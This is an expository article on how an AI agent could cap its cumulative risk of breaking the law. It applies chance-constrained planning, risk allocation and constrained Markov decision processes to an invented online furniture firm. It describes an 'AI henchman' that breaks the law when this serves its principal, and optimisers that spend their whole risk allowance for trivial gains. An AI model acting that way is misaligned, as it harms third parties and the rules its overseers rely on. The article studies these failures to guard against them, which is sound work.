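# Cumulative risk budgets for AI agents: chance-constrained planning, risk allocation and legal prohibitions

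## Why a limit on each act does not limit the total risk of illegality

A cumulative risk budget is the total risk that an agent may take over a whole task or period. Each risky act uses some of it, and once too little remains, the agent has to stop taking risks. Researchers in robotics and safe reinforcement learning (the study of systems that learn by trial and error while respecting constraints) have methods for bounding the probability that anything goes wrong over a whole course of action and dividing that bound among the steps. Their constraints are typically physical, such as that a drone must not hit a wall. It is less clear whether these methods suit an AI agent whose constraint is the law, because the agent often cannot be certain whether an act is legal.

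An AI agent here is software that acts to pursue a goal. It sends emails, edits records, buys things and accepts terms, whereas a plain chatbot only produces text.

### The proposal that agents refuse illegal acts

O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues propose in *Law-Following AI* (*Fordham Law Review*, 2025) that developers design AI agents to refuse illegal acts even when their principal (the person or body they serve) orders them. They call such an agent a law-following AI and contrast it with an AI henchman, which is loyal to its principal and breaks the law whenever doing so serves the principal's interests on balance. They compare the henchman to a drug smuggler who scrupulously obeys traffic laws, since both obey the law only while obedience is useful.

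The proposal focuses on central parts of criminal law, constitutional law and basic tort law (the law of civil wrongs such as negligence) rather than on every law, and it presents the case as strongest where agents stand in for government officials. It also differs from older scholarship, which imagined programmers translating a few legal rules into code. Current AI systems can read statutes and court decisions in ordinary language, so an agent could work out what the law requires much as a lawyer does. Unlike a hard-coded rule, which returns yes or no, such an agent will often conclude only that an act is probably legal.

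O'Keefe and colleagues are "open to the possibility" that a law-following AI may run some legal risk, meaning that it may sometimes take an act that it judges could be illegal. The version posted online before publication, *Law-Following AI* (2025), was firmer and said that such agents "should be permitted" to run some legal risk. In the published article, they leave the right amount of risk as an open research question and say only that it is probably not zero, at least for some laws. They note that it is hard to predict how a law will apply to a given set of facts, and that legal systems probably need some disobedience to evolve.

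The article also leaves open how the agent should form its judgment. The agent could reason from the legal materials itself, but then it might reach radically unorthodox conclusions and act on them. The article leans towards having the agent predict how a court would decide. However, many rules that bind the executive branch never come before a court, so there is little to predict for those. The agent also must not count an act as legal because it could win a favourable ruling by bribing the judge or hiding the evidence.

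In a follow-up report, *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026) repeat that an agent must be able to judge whether an act runs an "undue risk" of illegality, because asking a human lawyer every time would make the agent far less efficient. They add that agents should probably obey many laws less than perfectly, since people resent perfect enforcement even of rules they approve of, such as traffic laws. How much risk counts as undue remains open.

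### A procedure that takes one act at a time

The nearest thing to an algorithm is older than the article. O'Keefe (2022), in *Law-Following AI 1*, wrote out a short piece of pseudocode (plain English laid out like a program) for an agent that is considering some act X on its principal's behalf:

- If X is clearly illegal, the agent does not do X.
- If X may be illegal, the agent gives all the relevant facts, without slant, to a legal adviser called the Counselor. It obtains the Counselor's opinion on the expected legal consequences, weighs those against the benefit to the principal, and decides.
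- Otherwise, the agent does X.

The Counselor could be a human lawyer, though O'Keefe expects one that is at least partly automated to be more robust and efficient in the long run. The Counselor advises on how an idealised dispute would be decided if everyone knew all the facts, so the agent cannot get a better answer by planning to conceal something. O'Keefe rejected the idea of telling the agent simply to minimise illegality, because it would become too risk-averse to be useful. He preferred to keep legal risk at an "acceptable level" by weighting it heavily in the agent's objective.

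The procedure assesses each act without counting the risk from earlier ones, so the hundredth doubtful act in a week gets the same treatment as the first. Putting a heavy weight on legal risk does not fix this. An agent with a long supply of doubtful acts that are worthwhile even after that weighting will take each of them, with no ceiling on the total risk. The last branch adds more risk, because acts that do not look doubtful enough to send to the Counselor go ahead with no legal weighing at all, yet few of them are certain to be legal.

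### A running example, and some terms

Consider a small firm that sells garden furniture online and has handed its marketing, record-keeping and contracts to an AI agent. Most of what the agent does raises no legal question. In an ordinary month, though, a hundred of its acts carry a small doubt:

| Kind of act | Example | Acts a month | Probability that each is illegal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marketing | Publishing a photograph whose licence is unclear | 60 | 0.2% |
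| Record-keeping | Keeping a former customer's address on file | 30 | 0.1% |
| Contracts | Charging a cancellation fee that consumer law may forbid | 10 | 1% |

The figures are invented to make the arithmetic definite. Estimating real ones is a hard problem in itself.

A *policy* is a rule that determines what the agent does in each situation. A *trajectory* is the whole sequence of situations and acts over a task or period, such as a month or a year of the furniture agent's work. The same policy can lead to many trajectories, depending on what customers and suppliers do. A *per-act threshold* forbids any act whose own probability of being a violation exceeds a fixed number. With a threshold of 1%, the furniture agent may take every act in the table.

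In the legal case, a *violation* is an act that is in fact illegal, whether or not anyone notices. But O'Keefe (2025), in *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?*, points out that the law imposes duties on persons, and an AI agent is not a person, so strictly speaking it has no duty to break. Lawmakers could impose duties on agents directly, or people could agree to call an agent's act a violation when a human who did the same thing would have broken the law. O'Keefe prefers real duties, largely because agents may come to do things that no human could, such as copying themselves or dealing with hundreds of people at once, and a court would then have no human equivalent to use as a comparison. The human comparison is adequate for the furniture agent because its acts are ordinary.

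In *Copyright-Bench*, Hui, Bloomfield and Kolt (2026) had AI agents choose images for commercial web pages, merchandise and investor presentations. They model an agent as a policy that takes an instruction and a pool of images and returns a selection. Half the images in the pool were in the public domain and half were under copyright, and an agent could tell them apart only by checking the files' metadata. Every task had a lawful solution, but the agents still picked copyrighted images in some tasks. A task counts as a violation if the agent selects *at least one* restricted image. Breaking the law at least once in a year is the same kind of event on a larger scale.

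### How small doubts add up

Suppose an agent takes n acts, each with probability p of being illegal, and suppose that whether one act is illegal has no bearing on whether another is. The chance that a given act is legal is 1 − p. The chance that all n are legal is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times. So the chance of at least one violation is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

With p at 1% and n at 100, the chance that every act is legal is 0.99^100, or about 37%, which leaves a 63% chance of at least one violation. If p falls to 0.1% and n rises to 1,000, the chance of a violation is still 63%. When p is small, this chance depends almost entirely on the product n × p, which is 1 in both cases. A stricter threshold therefore reduces the total risk only until the volume of work grows by the same factor, and software agents are appealing largely because they can do so much work.

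The same calculation applies to benchmarks that report the share of tasks with a violation, because that share is a rate per task. An agent with a 2% rate has about a 64% chance of at least one violation over 50 independent tasks.

For the furniture firm, the chance that the agent gets through a month without a violation is 0.998^60 × 0.999^30 × 0.99^10, or about 78%. Here is what happens as the firm tightens the per-act threshold, if all the doubts are independent, every month is alike and the rest of the agent's acts are certainly legal:

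| Per-act threshold | Doubtful acts allowed a month | Chance of a violation in a month | Chance of a violation in a year | Expected violations in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 22% | 95% | 3.0 |
| 0.5% | 90 | 14% | 83% | 1.8 |
| 0.1% | 30 | 3% | 30% | 0.36 |
| 0.01% | 0 | 0% | 0% | 0 |

With a 1% limit on the risk of each act, no single act looks alarming, but a violation within the year is close to certain. With a 0.1% limit, the firm has given up all its doubtful marketing and contract work and still faces nearly a one-in-three chance of a violation within the year. If the total risk is what matters, the limit also rules out the wrong acts. Lowering it from 1% to 0.5% rules out the ten contract acts, which together add 0.10 to the month's expected violations, but still allows the sixty marketing acts, which together add 0.12.

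A firm can work backwards from a limit on the total risk to a limit on each act. If it wants at most a 5% chance of a violation over the year, and expects the agent to take 1,200 equally doubtful acts, each act may carry a probability of about 0.004%. But this calculation requires fixing the number of acts in advance. If the agent takes twice as many, the threshold has to halve, and a per-act rule does not include that adjustment.

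The independence assumption is doubtful. If the ten contract acts all use the same cancellation clause, they are either all legal or all illegal, so the chance of at least one violation is 1%, while the formula gives nearly 10%. Doubts that rest on a shared legal question do not compound as the formula describes, but if the clause turns out to be illegal, all ten acts are violations.

### Probability and expected number

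The idea of writing a numerical limit into the agent is older than the law-following proposal. In *Law-Following AI 1*, O'Keefe credits Michael St. Jules with an early informal discussion of it. In February 2020, St. Jules asked on the Effective Altruism Forum what would go wrong with such limits, for example if an agent were allowed only actions with a probability below 0.0001 of breaking any law, or only actions for which the expected number of broken laws is below 0.001. He also suggested separate limits for different laws, depending on how severe the penalties are, and insisted that the limits apply to breaking the law rather than to getting caught.

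The two limits measure different things, so neither is simply a stricter version of the other. The probability of breaking at least one law does not depend on how many laws an act would break. The expected number of broken laws does, because it is the sum of the chances of breaking each one. Suppose the furniture agent sends one newsletter to customers in thirty countries, and there is a 0.00005 chance that a defect in the consent form makes it illegal in all thirty. The newsletter passes the limit on probability, but its expected number of broken laws is 30 × 0.00005, or 0.0015, which fails the limit on expected number. A photograph with a 0.0005 chance of infringing a single copyright fails the limit on probability but passes the limit on expected number.

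Over a trajectory the gap can be enormous. Take a hundred photographs, each with a 1% chance of being unlicensed. The expected number of violations from publishing them all is 1, however the doubts are connected. The probability of at least one violation is another matter:

- If the doubts are independent, it is 63%.
- If all hundred came from one supplier whose licence is either good or bad for the whole batch, it is 1%, and the bad case brings a hundred violations.
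- If the firm knows that exactly one photograph is unlicensed and has lost track of which, it is 100%.

An owner who fears that the firm will lose its trading licence over a single violation should look at the probability of at least one violation, while an owner who expects to pay a fine for each violation should look at the expected number of violations.

As St. Jules worded them, both limits apply to single actions, so neither limits the total risk. A very busy agent could take ten thousand independent actions, each just under the 0.0001 limit, and have a 63% chance of a violation. A thousand actions just under the 0.001 limit give an expected total of almost one. Yet the 0.0001 limit would also keep a small firm from doing its ordinary business. It would forbid every doubtful action available to the furniture agent, since even the least doubtful has ten times that probability of being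 illegal.

St. Jules wanted the rule to tolerate some risk because an agent that puts legality above everything else will tend to do nothing. Inaction is the surest way to avoid breaking the law, although it can also be illegal, as when someone fails to file a tax return. Tightening the limit to zero would lead the agent to do nothing, and so, nearly always, would requiring it to wait for certainty. A useful agent must therefore be allowed some risk, and the furniture firm's owner would presumably rather set that amount for the year than for each photograph.

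Can anyone limit the total risk of illegality and still let the agent work? And is it right to limit the total, when the law forbids each illegal act individually and allows no yearly quota?

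## Joint chance constraints and how risk is allocated among steps

Engineers who plan routes for aircraft, cars and spacecraft also have to limit total risk and still get something done. Wind can push a drone into a wall however far away its planned path runs, so a planner can't guarantee a flight without a collision, but it can keep the probability of one below a limit the user chooses. Engineers call this requirement a *chance constraint*.

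### Individual and joint constraints

Suppose a plan has N steps, and let C_i be the statement that nothing goes wrong at step i: the drone is clear of the wall, or the act is legal. An *individual chance constraint* limits the risk at one step:

Pr(C_i) ≥ 1 − δ_i.

Here δ_i is the maximum allowed probability of a violation at step i. A per-act threshold is a set of individual chance constraints with the same δ_i for every act.

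A *joint chance constraint* limits the risk of the whole plan:

Pr(C_1 and C_2 and … and C_N) ≥ 1 − Δ.

The probability that all N statements are true must be at least 1 − Δ, so the probability of one or more violations along the trajectory is at most Δ.

Abraham Charnes and William Cooper, who worked on business planning under uncertainty, introduced chance constraints in the 1950s. Bruce Miller and Harvey Wagner studied joint chance constraints in 1965.

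*Mixed Strategy for Constrained Stochastic Optimal Control* (Ono, El Chamie and colleagues, 2016) gives an example from spaceflight. Before the rovers Spirit and Opportunity entered the Martian atmosphere, operators on the ground had to decide on final course corrections. The minimum probability of a successful landing was 91% for Spirit and 96% for Opportunity, so Δ in the notation above was 9% and 4% respectively. People choose Δ, and the methods below only find a good plan that respects it.

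### Replacing the joint constraint with separate limits

To check a joint constraint exactly, a planner needs the probability that all N statements are true together. Errors carry over from step to step (a gust at step 3 leaves the drone out of place at step 4), so the planner cannot simply multiply the probabilities for the separate steps. It has to integrate the joint probability distribution of all the positions over every combination that avoids the walls. For a vehicle that moves in two dimensions over ten steps, this integral has twenty dimensions. In general no formula gives the answer directly, and a grid with only ten points along each dimension would have 10^20 points. *Trajectory Planning Under Environmental Uncertainty With Finite-Sample Safety Guarantees* (Lefkopoulos and Kamgarpour, 2021) notes that the calculation is generally feasible only in low dimensions, even for a single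 path already chosen. A planner still looking for the best path would have to repeat it for every candidate.

In the legal version, each of a hundred acts may be legal or illegal, which gives 2^100 possible combinations. An exact answer needs a probability for each combination, and nobody could estimate that many.

Planners get round the problem with the *union bound*, or Boole's inequality. If A_i is the event of a violation at step i, then

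Pr(A_1 or A_2 or … or A_N) ≤ Pr(A_1) + Pr(A_2) + … + Pr(A_N).

An outcome with two violations counts once on the left and twice on the right, so the sum on the right is always at least as large as the left side. The inequality holds whether or not the events are independent.

This lets the planner break up the joint constraint by choosing limits δ_1, …, δ_N that sum to no more than Δ and keeping the risk at each step i below δ_i. The probability of any violation is then at most the sum of the δ_i, which is at most Δ. Each limit involves only one step, so one-dimensional integrals replace the twenty-dimensional one. Dividing Δ in this way is called *risk allocation*. *Probabilistic Planning for Continuous Dynamic Systems under Bounded Risk* (Ono, Williams and Blackmore, 2014) credits the decomposition to the mathematician András Prékopa. In 2008, Ono and Williams had developed the idea of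 treating the limits as shares of a scarce resource.

For the furniture agent's ordinary month, the sum is 60 × 0.2% + 30 × 0.1% + 10 × 1%, or 25%. The true probability of a violation is 22% if all the doubts are independent, and about 15% if the ten contract acts share one cancellation clause. The owner can rely on 25% as an upper bound without knowing which case applies.

The union bound has a price, because a plan that satisfies the separate limits may be safer than the owner asked for, and therefore costlier than necessary. How much safer depends on how the violations overlap:

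- If no two violations can happen in the same run, the sum is exact and nothing is lost.
- If the violations are independent and Δ is small, very little is lost. With Δ at 1%, the true risk can still reach a little over 0.99%.
- If all N violations happen together or not at all, as with acts under a single clause, and the shares are equal, the true risk is only Δ/N.

Ono and colleagues argue that most practical problems are closer to the first case than the last. A vehicle that hits one obstacle usually does not hit another, and a collision at one moment does not usually imply another later. It is much less clear that the same is true of legal doubts, since many acts may depend on the same reading of a statute.

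The bound is also of little use when the total is large. Over twelve months, the furniture agent's violation probabilities sum to 300%, but no probability can exceed 100%. The sum is still the expected number of violations, so a plan that satisfies the separate limits also keeps the expected number to at most Δ.

### From a share of risk to a safety margin

A limit on probability is not yet something that a vehicle can follow. To turn it into a distance, Ono and colleagues assume that the vehicle's position follows a Gaussian distribution, the familiar bell curve, around its planned position. Let σ be the standard deviation of the error in the direction of the wall. The probability of crossing the wall is then at most δ if the planned path stays at least

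m = σ × Φ⁻¹(1 − δ)

away from it. The factor Φ⁻¹(1 − δ) is the number of standard deviations that a Gaussian error exceeds with probability δ. Some values:

| Share of risk δ | Safety margin m |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.28σ |
| 1% | 2.33σ |
| 0.1% | 3.09σ |
| 0.01% | 3.72σ |
| 0.001% | 4.26σ |

The planner can now forget about probability and solve an ordinary problem: find the cheapest path that keeps these distances.

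If Δ is 1% and the plan has a hundred steps, equal shares give each step 0.01%. The margin is then 3.72σ, compared with 2.33σ if the whole 1% went to a single step. A limit a hundred times stricter makes the margin only 60% wider, because a bell curve falls away so quickly at its edges. Legal doubt usually can't be reduced so easily. An agent that doubts whether it may use a photograph has no physical margin to widen. It can search for the licence, ask a lawyer or choose another picture, but there is no reason to expect any of these to cut the doubt a hundredfold for 60% more effort.

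The margin also depends on σ, which tends to grow along the route as disturbances accumulate, so the same share of risk requires a wider margin late in the plan than early on. Ono and colleagues slow this growth by letting the vehicle correct its course. But a correction may call for more thrust than the engine has, and then the error no longer follows the bell curve the planner assumes. They therefore set aside part of Δ for the chance that the engine reaches its limit, and the rest covers the chance of a crash.

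### Giving the risk to the steps that need it

Equal shares are the simplest allocation, but usually not the best one. Ono and colleagues explain why with a racing car. The driver wants to finish as fast as possible while keeping the probability of hitting a wall during the race below 0.1%. A good driver cuts close to the wall at the corner and stays well away on the straights, rather than keeping the same distance everywhere, because driving near the wall shortens the path only at the corner.

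Suppose the track has nine straights and one corner. Splitting the total risk of 0.1% equally gives each stretch 0.01% and a margin of 3.72σ. If each straight gets 0.001% instead, the corner can have 0.091% with the total unchanged. The margin on the straights then widens to 4.26σ, which does not slow the driver, and the margin at the corner narrows to 3.12σ.

A planner does not know in advance where the useful corners are. *Iterative risk allocation* finds them by trial. Pilipovsky and Tsiotras (2020), in *Covariance Steering with Optimal Risk Allocation*, use this version:

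1. Give every constraint at every step an equal share of Δ.
2. Find the cheapest plan that respects those shares.
3. Calculate the risk that this plan really runs at each constraint. Where the risk equals the share, the constraint binds: it is holding the plan back. Where the risk is lower, part of the share is spare.
4. Cut each spare share part of the way down towards the risk that the plan really runs.
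5. Divide the freed risk equally among the constraints that bind.
6. Return to step 2, and stop when the cost hardly changes any more.

With four stretches of wall and a Δ of 1%, each stretch starts with a share of 0.25%. The first plan might run the full 0.25% risk at each of two bends but only 0.05% on each of two straights. Each straight's new share is a weighted average of its old share and the risk the plan ran there. With a weight of 0.7 on the old share, the new share is 0.7 × 0.25% + 0.3 × 0.05% = 0.19%. The two straights together free 0.12%, so each bend's share rises to 0.31%, and the planner solves the problem again.

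The cost can never go up from one round to the next, because the old plan still satisfies all the new limits. The cuts removed only risk allowance that the plan was not using, and the other limits became looser.

When a constraint can be satisfied in several ways, the planner needs to allocate risk to only one of them. If the racing car can take either of two routes, Ono and colleagues' planner finds the best path along each route using the full 0.1% risk budget, then picks the faster. The car takes only one route, so the risks do not add. Similarly, a vehicle avoids a rectangular obstacle as long as it is beyond any one of the four sides. Lefkopoulos and Kamgarpour prove that a planner can allocate the obstacle's whole share of the risk to that one side, instead of splitting it among all four, without reducing safety.

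Many legal rules offer this kind of choice. Under European data-protection law, a firm may keep a customer's address because the customer consented or because a tax rule requires the record. If the furniture agent relies on the tax rule, it needs a share of the risk budget only for the chance that the rule does not require the record. The true risk is lower than that share, since the consent might be valid even if the tax argument fails.

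### How well the methods did in simulation

Ono and colleagues tested their planner on a vehicle that had to cross a unit square in ten steps and avoid a square obstacle. They placed the obstacle at random and repeated the test 100 times. The limit Δ was 1%, and they estimated the true probability of failure by simulating each plan a million times. The cost measures control effort, a rough stand-in for fuel. The averages were:

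| Method | Probability of failure | Cost | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimised shares, with course corrections | 0.96% | 0.666 | 54.8 s |
| Optimised shares, without corrections | 0.95% | 0.672 | 25.0 s |
| Equal, fixed shares | 0.022% | 0.726 | 0.42 s |
| Particle Control, 100 samples | 12.4% | 0.635 | 41.7 s |

Giving every step an equal share of the risk left about 98% of the permitted risk unused, because a path comes near the obstacle at only a few of its steps. Optimising the shares lowered the objective value in every one of the 100 runs, by about 8% on average with course corrections, but took far longer to compute.

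The last row shows what can happen when a planner does not use the union bound. Particle Control samples possible futures and looks for the best plan that fails in no more than the permitted fraction of them. It would find the exact optimum with infinitely many samples, but with 100, its plans failed more than twelve times as often as the limit allowed, probably because a plan can fit the sampled futures and still do badly in others. More samples would help, but with 300 a single problem took over an hour, and with 1,000 the computer ran out of memory.

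The same authors also compared their method with a planner that has no limit on risk and simply pays a penalty for each collision. This bears directly on the advice in *Law-Following AI 1* to weight legal risk heavily in the agent's objective. Using a simpler vehicle and the same random obstacles, they tried three penalties:

- With a penalty of 1, the planner drove straight through the obstacle every time, because the penalty was smaller than the cost of going round.
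- With a penalty of 10, the probability of failure ranged from 9.6% to 100%, depending on where the obstacle was.
- With a penalty of 100, it ranged from 0.9% to about 12%.

So the same weight led to very different risks in different situations. A heavier weight makes a violation less likely, but the person who sets it cannot tell how likely one still is. With a chance constraint, the owner sets the allowed probability of a violation and lets the plan's objective value vary.

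The cost of a plan can jump as the risk limit Δ is tightened. In a simulated room, a vehicle could reach its goal through a narrow gap or by a detour. With a limit of 10%, the planner took the gap, at a cost of 1.21. With 1% it took the detour, at 3.64, and with 0.1% the cost rose only slightly, to 3.84. An owner who accepts the cost of the 1% limit might as well choose the 0.1% limit. It is therefore worth computing the plan for several values of Δ before choosing one.

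Pilipovsky and Tsiotras tested iterative allocation on a problem in which one spacecraft had to dock with another in orbit. It had fifteen steps of four seconds each and had to stay inside a wedge-shaped region visible from the other spacecraft. They set Δ at 3%. With equal shares, the true probability of leaving the region was 1.23%. With iterative allocation, it was 2.998%, and most of the risk went to the two boundaries near the path.

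That is a success by the usual standard, since the plan uses nearly all of the permitted risk, but the objective improved only slightly. An optimiser incurs no penalty for risk below the limit, so it will take on more for almost any gain. This may be harmless on a spacecraft. But a law-following agent built the same way would more than double its chance of breaking the law to save its owner a trivial sum, as long as the total risk stayed within Δ. Its designers would want to penalise legal risk even below the limit, as well as cap the total.

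### Three tasks for the furniture agent

Suppose the furniture agent has three tasks this month: choosing photographs for a catalogue, clearing out old customer records and rewriting the firm's cancellation terms. The owner wants at most a 1% chance that anything in the three tasks is illegal. Caution costs money, because the agent has to search for licences, pay for a lawyer's time or give up profitable terms. Assume that reducing the probability of illegality in task i to δ_i costs c_i/δ_i dollars, so halving the risk doubles the cost. The invented values of c_i are 1 for the photographs, 4 for the records and 25 for the terms.

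| Task | c | Equal share | Cost | Best share | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 1 | 0.333% | $300 | 0.125% | $800 |
| Records | 4 | 0.333% | $1,200 | 0.25% | $1,600 |
| Cancellation terms | 25 | 0.333% | $7,500 | 0.625% | $4,000 |
| Total | | 1% | $9,000 | 1% | $6,400 |

If the firm starts with equal shares and moves 0.01 percentage points of risk from the photographs to the cancellation terms, it pays about $9 more for the photographs and saves about $220 on the terms. The total cost is lowest when a small transfer of risk between any two tasks no longer saves anything. The saving from a little more risk on task i is proportional to c_i/δ_i², so at the best allocation this quantity is the same for all three tasks. Each share is then proportional to the square root of c_i. The square roots are 1, 2 and 5, which sum to 8, so the best shares are one eighth, two eighths and five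 eighths of 1%.

Most of the risk goes where caution costs the most. Compared with equal shares, the agent is more careful about photographs, where caution costs little, and less careful about the cancellation terms. But the firm can shift too much risk. If it made the shares proportional to c itself, the cancellation terms would get 0.83% and the total cost would be $9,000, the same as with equal shares.

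The example also shows a limit of iterative risk allocation. Each task uses its full share from the start, since any extra risk would save money, so the procedure has no unused risk to move and stops at a cost of $9,000. This allocation is not the best one even though every constraint binds, a condition that Pilipovsky and Tsiotras describe as sufficient for the best allocation. A planner that optimises the plan and the shares together, as the one by Ono and colleagues does, would find the $6,400 solution.

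An allocation that saves the firm money may harm other people. The calculation allows the largest chance of illegality in the cancellation terms, where the victims would be the firm's own customers, and it ignores how badly a violation would hurt them. The owner could add that harm to the costs, or set separate limits for different kinds of violation. Ono and colleagues set separate limits for a simulated air taxi flying from Provincetown to Bedford in Massachusetts. They allow a 10% chance of missing the right runways, a 10% chance of missing the scenic area, and only a 0.01% chance of entering a no-fly zone. The planner therefore can't accept a higher risk of entering a no-fly zone in return for a lower risk of missing the scenic area. In one scenario, the simulated chance of entering a no-fly zone was 0.0027%, compared with 37% for an older planner that ignored uncertainty, and the flight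 cost about 14% more.

### What the guarantee depends on

A joint constraint covers only the steps on the planner's list. In one of Ono and colleagues' simulations, the path appears to cut across the corner of an obstacle, because the vehicle is outside the obstacle at each listed time step but passes through it in between. They suggest tightening the constraints to prevent this. A law-following agent has an equivalent gap if it can take an action that nobody thought to assess. That action uses none of the risk budget, so if it is illegal, the 1% limit does not cover the full risk that the owner cares about.

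The guarantee also requires the probabilities to be correct. Lefkopoulos and Kamgarpour study vehicles moving among obstacles whose positions are uncertain, such as other cars. Their problem is closer to the legal case than the racing car is, because an agent usually knows what it is about to do but is unsure where the legal limit is. Earlier planners had assumed that the mean and spread of an obstacle's position were known exactly, but in practice they must be estimated from data.

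They show how much this matters with a simple example. A planner has to keep a quantity x above an uncertain obstacle δ, with a small permitted probability of failure. It knows the spread of δ but estimates the average from samples, then adds the margin that would meet the limit for a normal distribution if the estimate were exact. Half the time the estimate is too low, so the margin is too small and the true risk exceeds the limit. More samples make the typical excess smaller, but the chance of exceeding the limit stays at 50%.

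They widen the margin to fix this, using the number of samples to calculate how far the estimates could plausibly be from the truth and adding enough distance to cover that error. This guarantees, with high confidence in the estimates, that the probability of a collision is below the limit. The calculation needs repeated, independent observations of the same obstacle. A carmaker can collect thousands of recordings of how other drivers behave, but the furniture firm has nothing comparable for a cancellation clause that no court has considered.

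## Limits on the expected number of violations

A joint chance constraint limits the probability that anything goes wrong. Most work on safe reinforcement learning instead has the designer assign a number, called a cost, to each unwanted event, and requires the agent to keep the expected sum of these costs below a fixed limit. If every violation has a cost of 1 and everything else has a cost of 0, the expected sum is the expected number of violations.

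### The constrained Markov decision process

A Markov decision process is the standard model of an agent that acts step by step. At each step the agent is in some state, takes an action, collects a reward and moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action. A *constrained Markov decision process* (CMDP) adds a cost for each action and a limit d on the total. Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026), in *CRAX*, take the definition from Eitan Altman's 1999 book on the subject. The agent looks for the policy π that solves

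maximise E[total reward under π], subject to E[total cost under π] ≤ d.

A law-following agent can keep to a limit on the expected number of violations even though it rarely learns whether an act was illegal. Each act adds its probability of being illegal to the expected number.

These models usually discount future costs, which is dangerous when the aim is to limit the number of violations. They multiply a cost t steps ahead by γ^t, where γ is slightly below 1. A steady cost of x per step then has a discounted total of x/(1 − γ), which is why *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) converts a limit of d on the discounted total into a limit of d(1 − γ) per step. If γ is 0.99 and d is 0.1, the agent may run a 0.1% risk of a violation at every step forever, and the expected number of violations after 10,000 steps is 10. A firm that wants to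 limit a year's violations should add up the costs undiscounted over a fixed number of steps, as the examples below do.

### Finding the best policy from visit frequencies

A computer can solve a small CMDP exactly. The trick is to search for *visit frequencies* (also called occupancy measures) rather than for a policy. For each step h, state s and action a, let q_h(s,a) be the probability that the agent is in state s at step h and takes action a. *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs* (2020) gives the conditions that these numbers must satisfy. None may be negative, the first step must match the starting state, and after that the visits to a state must equal the arrivals from the step before:

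Σ_a q_h(s,a) = Σ_{s′,a′} p(s | s′,a′) × q_{h−1}(s′,a′).

For example, if 30% of trajectories reach a point where a customer disputes a fee, the frequencies of the agent's possible actions at that point must sum to 30%.

The expected total reward is the sum of each frequency times its reward, and the expected total cost is the same sum with costs. The objective and constraints are linear in the frequencies, so the problem is a *linear programme*, which standard software solves quickly. *Compositional Planning for Logically Constrained Multi-Agent Markov Decision Processes* (2024) shows how to get the policy from the solution. The probability of taking action a in state s is the frequency of taking a in s divided by the total frequency of visits to s.

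Suppose an agent acts ten times. Each time it can choose a lawful act that earns 1 or a doubtful act that earns 3 and has a 5% chance of being illegal. The expected number of violations may not exceed 0.1. If x_h is the frequency of the doubtful act at step h, the expected reward is 10 + 2(x_1 + … + x_10) and the expected number of violations is 0.05(x_1 + … + x_10). The frequencies can therefore sum to at most 2. The agent takes two doubtful acts and eight lawful ones, and earns 14. Without the limit it would take ten doubtful acts and earn 30, with 0.5 expected violations.

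The linear programme needs a separate variable for every combination of step, state and action, so larger problems need another method. For example, an agent that may receive any email from a customer has too many possible states to list.

### The multiplier as a price

The *Lagrangian method* moves the limit into the objective. The agent maximises

E[total reward] − λ × (E[total cost] − d),

where λ, the *Lagrange multiplier*, is a penalty per unit of cost. For any fixed λ this is an ordinary problem without a constraint, in which each action earns its reward minus λ times its cost. The training program improves the policy for the current λ, then raises λ if the expected cost is above d and lowers it, though never below zero, if the cost is under d. Altman, in *Constrained Markov decision processes with total cost criteria*, shows that under suitable conditions the problem of finding the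 multiplier has the same optimal value as the original one.

In the ten-step example, a doubtful act earns 3 − 0.05λ after the penalty and a lawful act earns 1, so the two are equal when λ is 40. Raising the limit gives the same value. Another 0.05 expected violations would allow a third doubtful act, which adds 2 to the reward, or 2/0.05 = 40 reward units per expected violation.

An agent at its limit therefore chooses as if each illegal act subtracted 40 units from its reward. For a new act with a 10% chance of being illegal, the expected deduction is 4 units. The agent declines the act if it earns 3.5 units more than a lawful one, but if it earns 4.5 more, the agent gives up both its other doubtful acts to make room for it.

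A limit and a fixed fee respond differently when circumstances change. Suppose the doubtful acts come to earn 11 each. An agent that pays a fixed fee of 40 per expected violation would take all ten, since each still nets 9 after the fee. An agent under the limit would still take two, and the multiplier would rise to 200. Now suppose the agent has only one doubtful act to choose and would gain just 0.01 from it. The fee would deter the agent because the charge is 2, but the limit would not, since one doubtful act leaves half the budget unused and the multiplier is zero.

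An ordinary prohibition applies however much a person would gain by breaking it. In a CMDP, only a limit of zero has that effect; a fee or a positive limit does not. Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025), in *SB-TRPO*, argue for a zero limit wherever a violation is unacceptable. They think a positive limit suits costs such as battery use or wear, but that no amount of catastrophic failure is meaningfully "acceptable". Since costs are never negative, an expected total of zero also means the probability of a violation is zero.

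A law-following agent can't simply adopt their answer, since a zero limit would rule out nearly everything it does. It has to tolerate some risk because certainty is unavailable, but the multiplier instead makes it take whichever risks bring the most reward.

### From an expected number to a probability

Let N be the number of violations on a trajectory. Whenever there is at least one violation, N is 1 or more, so

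Pr(N ≥ 1) ≤ E[N].

This is a special case of *Markov's inequality*. In the ten-step example, it guarantees that the chance of any violation is at most 10%. If the two doubts are independent, the actual chance is 1 − 0.95², or 9.75%. If either both are justified or neither is, it is 5%.

Any limit below 1 on the expected number of violations is also a limit on the probability of at least one violation. Ono and colleagues therefore go too far in *Probabilistic Planning for Continuous Dynamic Systems under Bounded Risk* when they claim that constrained MDPs can limit only expected costs and "cannot guarantee strict upper bounds on the probability of constraint violation". This bound on the probability may be loose, but it is no looser than the union bound in their own planner, which also works by limiting the expected number of violations.

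A CMDP can also limit the probability exactly, if the designer counts only the first violation. To do this, the designer adds a flag to the state that records whether a violation has already happened. The first violation has a cost of 1 and later ones have a cost of 0, so the expected total cost equals the probability of any violation. In their 2016 paper on mixed strategies, Ono and colleagues themselves write a chance constraint as a limit on the expected value of a cost that is 1 if the trajectory contains any violation and 0 otherwise. The earlier paper also mentions one exception to its claim, a 2005 learning algorithm by Geibel and Wysotzki that limits the probability of entering an error state.

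The claim is more accurate for CMDPs as researchers typically use them. A common limit in benchmarks is a total cost of 25 per trial. Even if every violation had a cost of exactly 1, Markov's inequality would give only an upper bound of 25 on the probability of a violation, which is uninformative because no probability exceeds 1.

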